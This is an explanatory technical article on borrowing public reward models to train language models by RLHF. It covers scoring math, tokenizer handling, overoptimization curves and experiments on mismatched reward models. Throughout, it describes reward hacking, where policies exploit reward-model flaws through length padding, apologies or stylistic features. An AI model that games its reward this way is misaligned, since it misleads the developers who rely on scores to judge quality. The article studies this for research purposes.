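# Reusing public reward models to train language models they were not built for

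## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to borrow one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

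In the textbook version, a developer trains a reward model for one particular policy, using judgements of that policy's own answers. Many developers now download a reward model that somebody else trained on the answers of other language models. This is a borrowed reward model. Whether its scores stay trustworthy on answers unlike those it was trained on seems to depend on how the answers differ.

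### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give one answer a score, so reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected, either by a person or by another language model acting as judge. The label is only relative, and Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, with the chosen one merely less so.

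The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a study of how to evaluate reward models, use the standard form. If the reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, then the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

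where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts it.

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen answer is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second, and only 0.02 once the gap has reached 4. Pairs that the model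 ranks wrongly or scores closely therefore have the most effect on training.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The loss also stays the same if a different constant is added for each prompt, so nothing in training makes scores comparable between prompts. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one public reward model to score several preference datasets. Answers that labellers had rejected in one dataset averaged 12.08, while answers that labellers had preferred in another averaged −4.23. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

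Most reward models are modified language models. The developer takes a pretrained model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) with a linear layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. Ordinarily, developers use only the output at the last token, which is usually a special end-of-text marker. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast, single-pass models. A reward model built this way keeps its base model's vocabulary and much of its knowledge.

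### Choosing answers and changing the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user sees the winner:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j).$$

Malik and colleagues used $N = 16$ in their tests. The policy's weights never change, so every candidate is something the policy could have written without the reward model. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change which answer is picked.

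Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the policy itself. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are common algorithms of this kind. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a theoretical and experimental study, write the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

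Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty helps the policy keep the abilities it already had. It also keeps the policy's answers similar to the ones it wrote at the start, which matters if the reward model is reliable only on such answers.

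In best-of-N sampling, the reward model has to pick a good answer from those generated by a fixed language model. Policy-gradient training uses the scores to change the language model, so the reward model has to keep scoring sensibly as the answers change. The size of the score differences also matters in this kind of training, as well as their order.

### The textbook pipeline and the download

The textbook pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good example answers. The developer samples pairs of answers from the resulting checkpoint, pays labellers to compare them, and trains a reward model on the labels. The reward model then scores answers from the policy, the language model being trained, which starts from the SFT checkpoint. The reward model usually starts from that checkpoint too, and the answers it was trained on were sampled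 from it.

An answer is on-policy if it was sampled from the policy being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that, when discussing preference data, practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement learning theorists do, to mean answers from the current family of models. Such answers are useful because models phrase things differently, and a reward model needs to be most robust on the kinds of answers it will score while the policy is trained. The policy's answers change as it trains, so one round of labels may not be enough. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

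Few teams can afford to collect their own human preference data, which by Lambert's account costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A smaller contract, at about $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. Vendors also favour large or famous customers. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so new teams often use AI-generated labels or off-the-shelf reward models instead. Reproducibility is another reason to use a public reward model, and Chang and colleagues chose one partly so that outsiders could repeat their work.

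In 2023 there were few public reward models to borrow. *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, an Interconnects newsletter post from that year, described the reward model as the one part of the RLHF pipeline that researchers had never had substantive access to. Researchers can now choose from many. The models below appear in the rankings that Malik and colleagues published, in the list of public reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), or in the documentation of current training software.

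| Reward model | Developer | Base model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork | Qwen3 | 8 billion |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27 billion |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Nicolai Dorka | Gemma 2 | 27 billion |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | infly | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Lou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
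| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| internlm2-7b-reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM2 | 7 billion |

Most of these descend from a handful of open model families, and several date from 2024. They remain popular all the same. The page for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, showed 62,006 downloads in a single month of 2026. (Downloads are a loose proxy for use, since one training cluster can account for many.)

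### What can fail to match

"Mismatch" covers several differences between a borrowed reward model and one built in-house. These differences often occur together, which makes experiments hard to interpret unless researchers vary them separately.

The most direct difference is in the answers. A reward model trained on other models' writing learned from answers whose lengths, formatting and typical mistakes differ from the new policy's. It may not have learned to penalize an error the new policy makes constantly, even if it penalizes errors the policy never makes.

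A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints from which it descends, so "same lineage" is ambiguous unless the shared checkpoint is specified. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 8B SFT both start from Llama 3.1 8B Base but differ in post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They share a lineage if the base model counts, but not if only post-training does. Malik and colleagues treat a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as mismatched with a policy built on Tulu 3 8B SFT.

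A reward model can start from the same checkpoint as the policy it scores and still learn mostly from other models' answers. Malik and colleagues trained some of their reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was also their policy, on 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had compared answers from a wide pool of models. A developer could also do the reverse, by collecting labels on the policy's own answers and using them to train a reward model from a different base model, such as Qwen.

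Prompts can also differ from those in the reward model's training data. A reward model trained mostly on short chat questions may have to score code, or responses to instructions with a dozen formal constraints, and it can fail there even if the policy's style is familiar. Machine-learning researchers call these differences in prompts and answers distribution mismatch. Lineage concerns the reward model's weights, and affects how it generalizes from its training data.

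A downloaded reward model can also be out of date, because it stays fixed while policies keep improving. A reward model from 2024 may have to score a 2026 policy whose mistakes are subtler than any in the reward model's training pairs. Reward models built in-house have a milder form of this problem, because each update moves the policy's answers further from those the labellers saw. With a borrowed reward model, that gap may already exist when training starts.

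### Getting an answer from one model to the other

A policy writes its answer as a sequence of integers, each standing for a token. The component that converts text to integers and back is the tokenizer, and model families have their own. The integer for a common English word in Llama's vocabulary may mean something unrelated in Qwen's. If the two models use different tokenizers, the answer has to travel as plain text:

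1. The training program decodes the policy's tokens into text and removes the policy's special markers.
2. It wraps the prompt and answer in the reward model's chat template, the fixed layout that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
3. The reward model's tokenizer converts the result into that model's own integers.
4. The reward model runs once and returns the score at the final token.
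5. The program attaches the score to the policy's original tokens and computes the update from those.

verl's *Config Explanation*, the settings guide for an open training library, gives the same order for the middle steps: decode, apply the reward model's template, score. Two models can share a tokenizer and still need this treatment because their templates differ.

The last step is easy to get wrong because decoding and re-encoding do not reliably return the original tokens. Hugging Face's technical guide *Agentic RL* stresses that reinforcement learning must optimize the exact tokens the policy produced. This is manageable with one score per answer, since only the score has to be passed back. It is harder with reward models that give meaningful scores partway through an answer, such as those in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), because positions in one tokenization must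 then be matched with positions in the other.

Errors with special tokens are harder to notice. The score comes from the last position, so a missing end marker or misplaced padding means it comes from the wrong token. If an answer was cut off at the length limit, the template may still add an end marker, and the reward model then scores the fragment as a finished answer. Skywork removed the beginning-of-text marker from the templates of its first reward models because the template and the tokenizer could each add one. For the second series, Skywork advises users to leave out system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and to stay within 16,384 tokens. So when a policy trains with a system prompt, the reward model scores its answers without those instructions, unless the developer puts them elsewhere in the input.

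The scale of the scores also matters, because a value of $\lambda$ that suits one reward model can be badly wrong for its replacement. For example, if an update raises the average reward by 1 and the KL divergence by 10, then with $\lambda = 0.05$ the objective rises by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and training reinforces the update. If a second reward model ranked every answer identically but gave scores a tenth the size, the same update would change the objective by $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, and training would discourage it.

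Developers usually deal with this by normalizing the scores: they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does this within each group of answers to one prompt, which removes the arbitrary zero and the arbitrary unit but also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Chang and colleagues calculate that if one answer in a group of 16 beats 15 equally scored answers, it gets a normalized advantage of 3.75 whether it led by 1.0 or 0.1. A tiny difference that is mostly noise then carries as much weight as a large one.

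These engineering details have shaped the research. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N but only 17 with PPO, and all 17 used the same tokenizer as the policy because mixing tokenizers was "complicated to implement". Their PPO experiments therefore did not directly test, for example, using a Qwen-based reward model to train a Llama-based policy. Others do combine model families. An example command in the *Reward Model* documentation for swift, another library, trains a Qwen2.5 policy with the InternLM2 reward model, and Chang and colleagues used a Qwen3-based reward model with a policy from the GLM family. The obstacle was always engineering, and newer software has reduced it. For example, NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* shows a setup in which the reward model has its own tokenizer setting.

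## How does mismatch change overoptimization and reward hacking?

Every reward model scores some answers wrongly, and training against it pushes a policy towards the answers it overrates. At first the policy usually improves on both the reward model's own score, called the proxy reward, and a better standard such as careful human judgement, called the gold reward. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls, which is called overoptimization. It is often caused by reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores in a way that fails the real aim, for example by padding its answers.

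A reused reward model can lead to overoptimization sooner than one built in-house, even if it has no more flaws. It was trained on other models' answers, and the new policy may write the kinds of answers the reward model overrates more often than those models did.

### The same flaws at new frequencies

Suppose policy A wrote the answers in a reward model's training data, and a developer now borrows that reward model to train policy B. Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on an answer, meaning its score minus the gold reward, with both on the same scale. As long as A could have written everything that B writes, the average error on B's answers to a prompt is

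$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_B}\big[e(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_B(y\mid x)\,e(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\pi_B(y\mid x)}{\pi_A(y\mid x)}\,e(x,y)\right].$$

The reward model's error on a given answer is the same whichever policy writes it. The average error differs between policies A and B only because they write each answer with different frequency. An answer that B writes ten times as often as A does counts ten times as much in B's average.

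*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose such a model overrates apologetic answers by 3 points and scores everything else correctly. If 1% of A's answers and 10% of B's contain an apology, the average error is 0.03 on A's answers and 0.3 on B's. A developer who checked the reward model on A's answers would see the flaw in only one of every hundred and could easily miss it.

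The harm comes from selection rather than from the average error itself, since adding 3 points to every answer would leave all the comparisons unchanged. If a share $p$ of a policy's answers contain an apology, a batch of $N$ answers contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For best-of-16, that is $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15% of prompts, for A and $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, for B. If the extra 3 points always determine which answer is selected, the selected answers contain apologies at these same rates. The rates are upper limits, because an excellent answer without an apology may still win. Policy A would need about 168 samples per prompt to reach 81%, so in this example the mismatch has the same effect as a tenfold increase in sampling.

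Policy-gradient training has the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the policy that maximizes the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original policy. Each answer's new probability is its original probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\lambda = 1$, a 3-point bonus multiplies the odds of an apology by about 20, assuming the answers otherwise score alike. Apologies then rise from 1% to 17% of A's answers, and from 10% to 69% of B's. Halving $\lambda$ raises A's share to 80%, so a policy that rarely makes the mistake at first is safe only under weak optimization.

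Real training only approximates that solution, and it can reinforce an answer only after the policy has produced it, so the number of answers sampled per prompt matters here too. With 16, B gives the algorithm something to reinforce on 81% of prompts from the first step.

Mismatch could also help, since the flaw would matter less for B than for A if B never apologized. But there is some reason to expect harm on balance. Reward-model training corrects mistakes that appear often in its preference pairs but does little to correct rare ones. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to be in answers that A rarely wrote, and a new policy may write those often.

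The formula is also limited when A almost never wrote a certain kind of answer. The ratio then becomes enormous or undefined, and the training data contain almost no evidence about how the reward model will score such an answer, so the score is an extrapolation.

### Two gaps instead of one

Even an in-house reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a consequence of that shift. According to its analysis, the standard method may not reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data. The paper proposes retraining the reward model with importance weights, which are the ratios in the formula above.

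Reusing a public reward model adds a gap between the preference data and the initial model to the existing gap between that data and the final model. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) treats the two gaps separately, whereas much of the theory of learning from fixed datasets considers only the gap between the data and the final model.

Mismatch weakens the KL penalty as a safeguard, because staying close to the starting policy helps only if the reward model is reliable on that policy's answers. A borrowed reward model may be unreliable on them even at a KL divergence of zero, when the policy hasn't changed.

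### The 2022 curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from OpenAI and involve no deliberate mismatch. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers sampled from the policy, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized the policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

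This design makes it inexpensive to compute the gold reward for every answer. It also leaves out one source of error, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth even where a person would disagree.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit their results:

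$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

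To find where each curve peaks, set its derivative to zero. For best-of-N,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

In both cases, a larger $\beta$ makes the peak earlier and lower. The numbers below are illustrative, not fitted values from the paper. $\alpha$ is 1 throughout, and $\beta$ increases by 50% for each method.

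| Method | β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.2 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 0.3 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 1.95 | 3.79 | 1.17 |

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which depends only on the number of samples. The peak is therefore at about $N = 1{,}400$ in the first row and about $N = 43$ in the second. Best-of-16, a common setting in reward-model tests, has a KL divergence of only about 1.8, which is before the peak in both rows. A reward model could therefore pass a best-of-16 test and still fail under heavier optimization.

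The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted new results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization, so the rows for the two methods aren't comparable.

### What mismatch might do to the curves

Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation of the two coefficients that bears directly on borrowing. Part of the shortfall in gold reward comes from ordinary noise. If the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

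$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind slows the improvement, which lowers $\alpha$, but it never makes the gold reward fall.

The researchers attribute the fall mainly to failures outside the reward model's training distribution, and associate these failures with $\beta$. For instance, longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the reward model still scores them higher.

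On this reading, a mismatched reward model should have a larger $\beta$, and the gold score should peak earlier, because the policy reaches unfamiliar answers after moving less from its starting point. The reward model's $\alpha$ may also be smaller if its scores are noisier on the new policy's answers. This extension of the argument is plausible, but the 2022 experiments did not test it, because their proxies learned from the policy's own answers and the policies, proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture.

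The nearest thing to a test was a comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, the larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse a reward model on a bigger version of the same policy. But both policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the same human demonstrations, so the comparison gives little evidence about policies with different training histories. Gao and colleagues call the comparison brief and list policy size as a subject for further work.

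Reward-model size mattered more. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all of them for reinforcement learning. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

An explicit KL penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward. It acted like stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer with a mismatched reward model can use the penalty to stop before the gold reward peaks, but not to make that peak higher.

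The formula also gives a rough estimate of the gain from refreshing a reward model, which a borrower often can't do. If a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. The gain is larger where overoptimization is worse. With $d = 3$ and four stages, it is about 1.7 for $\beta = 0.4$ and 2.5 for $\beta = 0.6$. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay constant between stages and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down for very short stages.

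No published study appears to have fitted curves like these while varying the mismatch between a reward model's training answers and the policy, so there is no measured $\beta$ for, say, a Llama-trained policy and a reward model trained on Qwen's answers. A suitable experiment would keep the reward models and the gold standard fixed, vary the policy, and continue optimizing well past the peak.

Newer work on the curves has kept the matched design. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of preference data and the amount of optimization jointly affect gold reward. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs. The gain in gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number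 of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, extra optimization can exploit only the reward model's mistakes.

Their theory contains a quantity that could stand in for one part of mismatch. In the model, only a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward. Suppose that borrowing makes the old comparisons less relevant to the new policy's answers, and treat this as a fall in $p$. With 300,000 comparisons and no limit on $K$, cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ceiling from about 4.2$\sigma$ to 3.6$\sigma$. That is a loss of only 14%, because the data enter through a logarithm. The useful KL budget shrinks by about 2.3.

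This illustration is probably too optimistic. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, answers without labels carry no information, so training does not push a policy toward them. A real reward model may wrongly give very high scores to answers unlike those in its training data, as in the apology example, and training then pushes the policy toward those answers.

### Whose answers should the reward model learn from?

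A more direct way to study mismatch is to keep the policy fixed and change the source of the reward model's training answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a small experiment on medical questions. The paper mainly examines a dilemma about excellent answers, which explains why someone might choose mismatched data on purpose.

The dilemma starts from a theoretical result. Suppose the gold reward of the initial policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a function $f$ turns each gold reward into a proxy reward, possibly in the wrong order but with the same overall spread. After ideal training with penalty $\lambda$, the expected gold reward is

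$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}.$$

Here $u$ is a proxy score and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive it. The result is an average of true quality, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score. The top tenth of scores carries about 15% of the weight when $\lambda = 1$ and about 63% when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Zhang and colleagues computed what happens when a reward model reverses the order of answers at one end of the scale. Errors among the best answers did little harm at small KL divergences but made the win rate collapse at larger ones. A reward model that ranked only the best 10% correctly came close to the optimum at moderate KL divergences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which have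 more influence on training.

The theory simplifies a good deal by making $f$ depend only on gold reward. Two equally good answers always get the same score, so the theory can't describe a reward model that prefers the one with an apology. It does show why a reward model's average accuracy on a policy may be a poor guide, because the policy will end up writing the answers that score highest, and those may be rare at the start of training.

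Because excellent answers are rare, a developer may want to collect them from a stronger model, which can supply them easily. But the reward model may then learn to reward the stronger model's habits as well as the quality of its answers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One learned from pairs of answers by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, another from pairs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third from both sets. GPT-4.1 labelled all the pairs. They then used each reward model to train the same policy with GRPO, keeping the settings the same.

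GPT-4.1 also judged each trained policy's answers against those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger related model that had already been post-trained. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, provided a second measure.

| Source of the reward model's training answers | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
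| The policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Training with the reward model that was trained only on Gemini's answers more than doubled the policy's win rate, raising it 11.6 percentage points above the untrained policy's. The reward model trained on the policy's own answers raised it by 16.0 points, so the mismatch reduced the gain by about a quarter. On HealthBench, the mismatch reduced the gain by about a fifth.

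This is good evidence about answer mismatch because the policy, the reward model's base and the labeller stayed the same. However, with about 1,000 test prompts, the 4.4-point difference has a standard error of roughly 2 points from the choice of prompts alone, and variation between training runs would add to that. The two sources of answers also differ in both quality and style, and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the worse result. Quality could matter because two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro may both be excellent, and a reward model trained only on such pairs learns little about recognizing a weaker policy's mistakes.

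The final win rates also don't show that the policy hacked the mismatched reward model. The policy may have learned less because, for example, the reward model gave its answers nearly the same score. Diagnosing overoptimization would require seeing the gold reward rise and then fall during training.

The reward model trained on both sources comes a little closer to reward hacking. It gave the best win rate as judged by GPT-4.1, but its HealthBench score was no better than with training on the policy's own answers alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemini's answers taught the reward model superficial features that an AI judge scores highly. The results fit this explanation, but the combined set was also twice as large, which alone could have raised the win rate.

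In a related measurement, a scorer weakened as answers improved. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics (checklists of criteria for each prompt), and a smaller model marked answers against them. The original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 66.2% of pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs written by the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% does not mean worse than guessing. In longer training runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly.

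Results from training with rubrics also suggest that the problem lies partly in how a reward model uses other models' answers. When GPT-4.1 refined the rubric checklists by comparing excellent answers from a pool of 16 leading models, the trained policy reached a win rate of 34.4% and a HealthBench score of 0.3513, higher than policies trained with any of the three conventional reward models. Its quality also held up for longer during extended training. Checking whether an answer recommends urgent imaging, for example, leaves less room for style to affect the score.

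The small scale of the experiment limits how far its results apply to popular public reward models. Some of those models were trained on millions of pairs written by many different models, whereas Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 pairs from each source. They note that such public reward models can work well on answers from other sources. A broad mixture may already contain answers much like the new policy's, so "off-policy" covers both data from Gemini alone and data from many models.

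### Two judges, one collapse

Reward models with nearly the same benchmark scores can have very different effects on a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing between two answers. RRM-32B is a specialized reward model, and Qwen3-14B is a general language model used as a judge. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on three public benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, RRM-32B scored 88.5% and Qwen3-14B 87.9%.

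Each judge then supervised PPO training of the same Qwen3-8B policy. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer from another model, STEP3-VL-10B. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, and also −1 if its answer was much longer than the reference. Both runs used the same settings.

The reward rose steadily with both judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average over eight benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation went from 53.9 to 59.1. The average collapsed with RRM-32B, which a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed.

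Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written judgements. They describe a verdict as spuriously correct when the judge picks the right answer for an unsound reason. For example, if a user is upset about a failed presentation, a judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic answer to a cold, clinical one, but cite the answer's bulleted list as the reason. Using Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasons behind correct verdicts, they found unsound reasons in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 36.7% and 20.1%.

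By the reweighting argument, this could matter a lot because training can make a reward model's rare mistakes common. In a benchmark's pairs, lists and sympathy may usually occur together, so a reward model that favors lists still picks the better answer most of the time. A policy in training can produce lists without the sympathy. It then writes many answers that the reward model overrates, though such answers were rare in the benchmark.

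The paired runs are ambiguous evidence about borrowing, though. Neither judge was trained specifically on this policy's answers. Qwen3-14B, the judge in the stable run, is more closely related to the policy because they belong to the same model family, but the two judges also differ in size and training. The runs show that two reward models with similar accuracy can lead to opposite results, but not how much of the difference came from their fit with the policy.

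Other runs in the same study isolate judge quality better. Lai and colleagues trained pairs of new judges, each pair from the same Qwen3 checkpoint, rewarding one judge for any correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. Policies trained with the second kind of judge had higher average scores, 59.7 against 57.6 with the 8-billion-parameter judges and 61.7 against 59.4 with the 14-billion-parameter ones. Both judges in a pair were used to train the same policy, so differences in model family can't explain these gains.

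Spurious correctness alone doesn't explain how well a judge trains a policy either. Training the larger judge for correct verdicts alone raised its rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the resulting policy did slightly better than with the original Qwen3-14B judge (59.4 against 59.1). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports related work in which generative reward models that reasoned before judging beat answer-only versions on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when the models were used to train a policy.

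### Small and large reward models on unfamiliar answers

If every reward model is somewhat mismatched to the policy it trains, its size may affect how badly it fails. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-Instruct series. They used each to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which had already learned math and coding through reinforcement learning. The reward models were trained on 82,000 public and in-house preference pairs, including some that the team generated with DeepSeek models. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this data did not include answers from the policy.

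With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. In the ArenaHard test, an AI judge compares answers to difficult user requests, and a style-controlled score adjusts for features such as length. The policy trained with the smallest reward model did noticeably worse on that score, and the policy trained with the largest did best. The largest reward model also led to a score about 3 percentage points higher than the smallest on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. The choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than 1 point.

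Training with the small reward model was also fragile. In one configuration, the best checkpoint came at step 350, before the run collapsed. Changing how the algorithm averaged its loss moved the best checkpoint to step 550, and squeezing the rewards into a limited range moved it to step 950. The step-950 checkpoint scored higher than the step-550 checkpoint on ordinary ArenaHard (50.8 versus 48.7) but lower on the style-controlled version (45.8 versus 46.6). The two checkpoints come from different configurations, so the comparison doesn't show overoptimization within a single run, but it does suggest that some of the gain in the ordinary score came from style.

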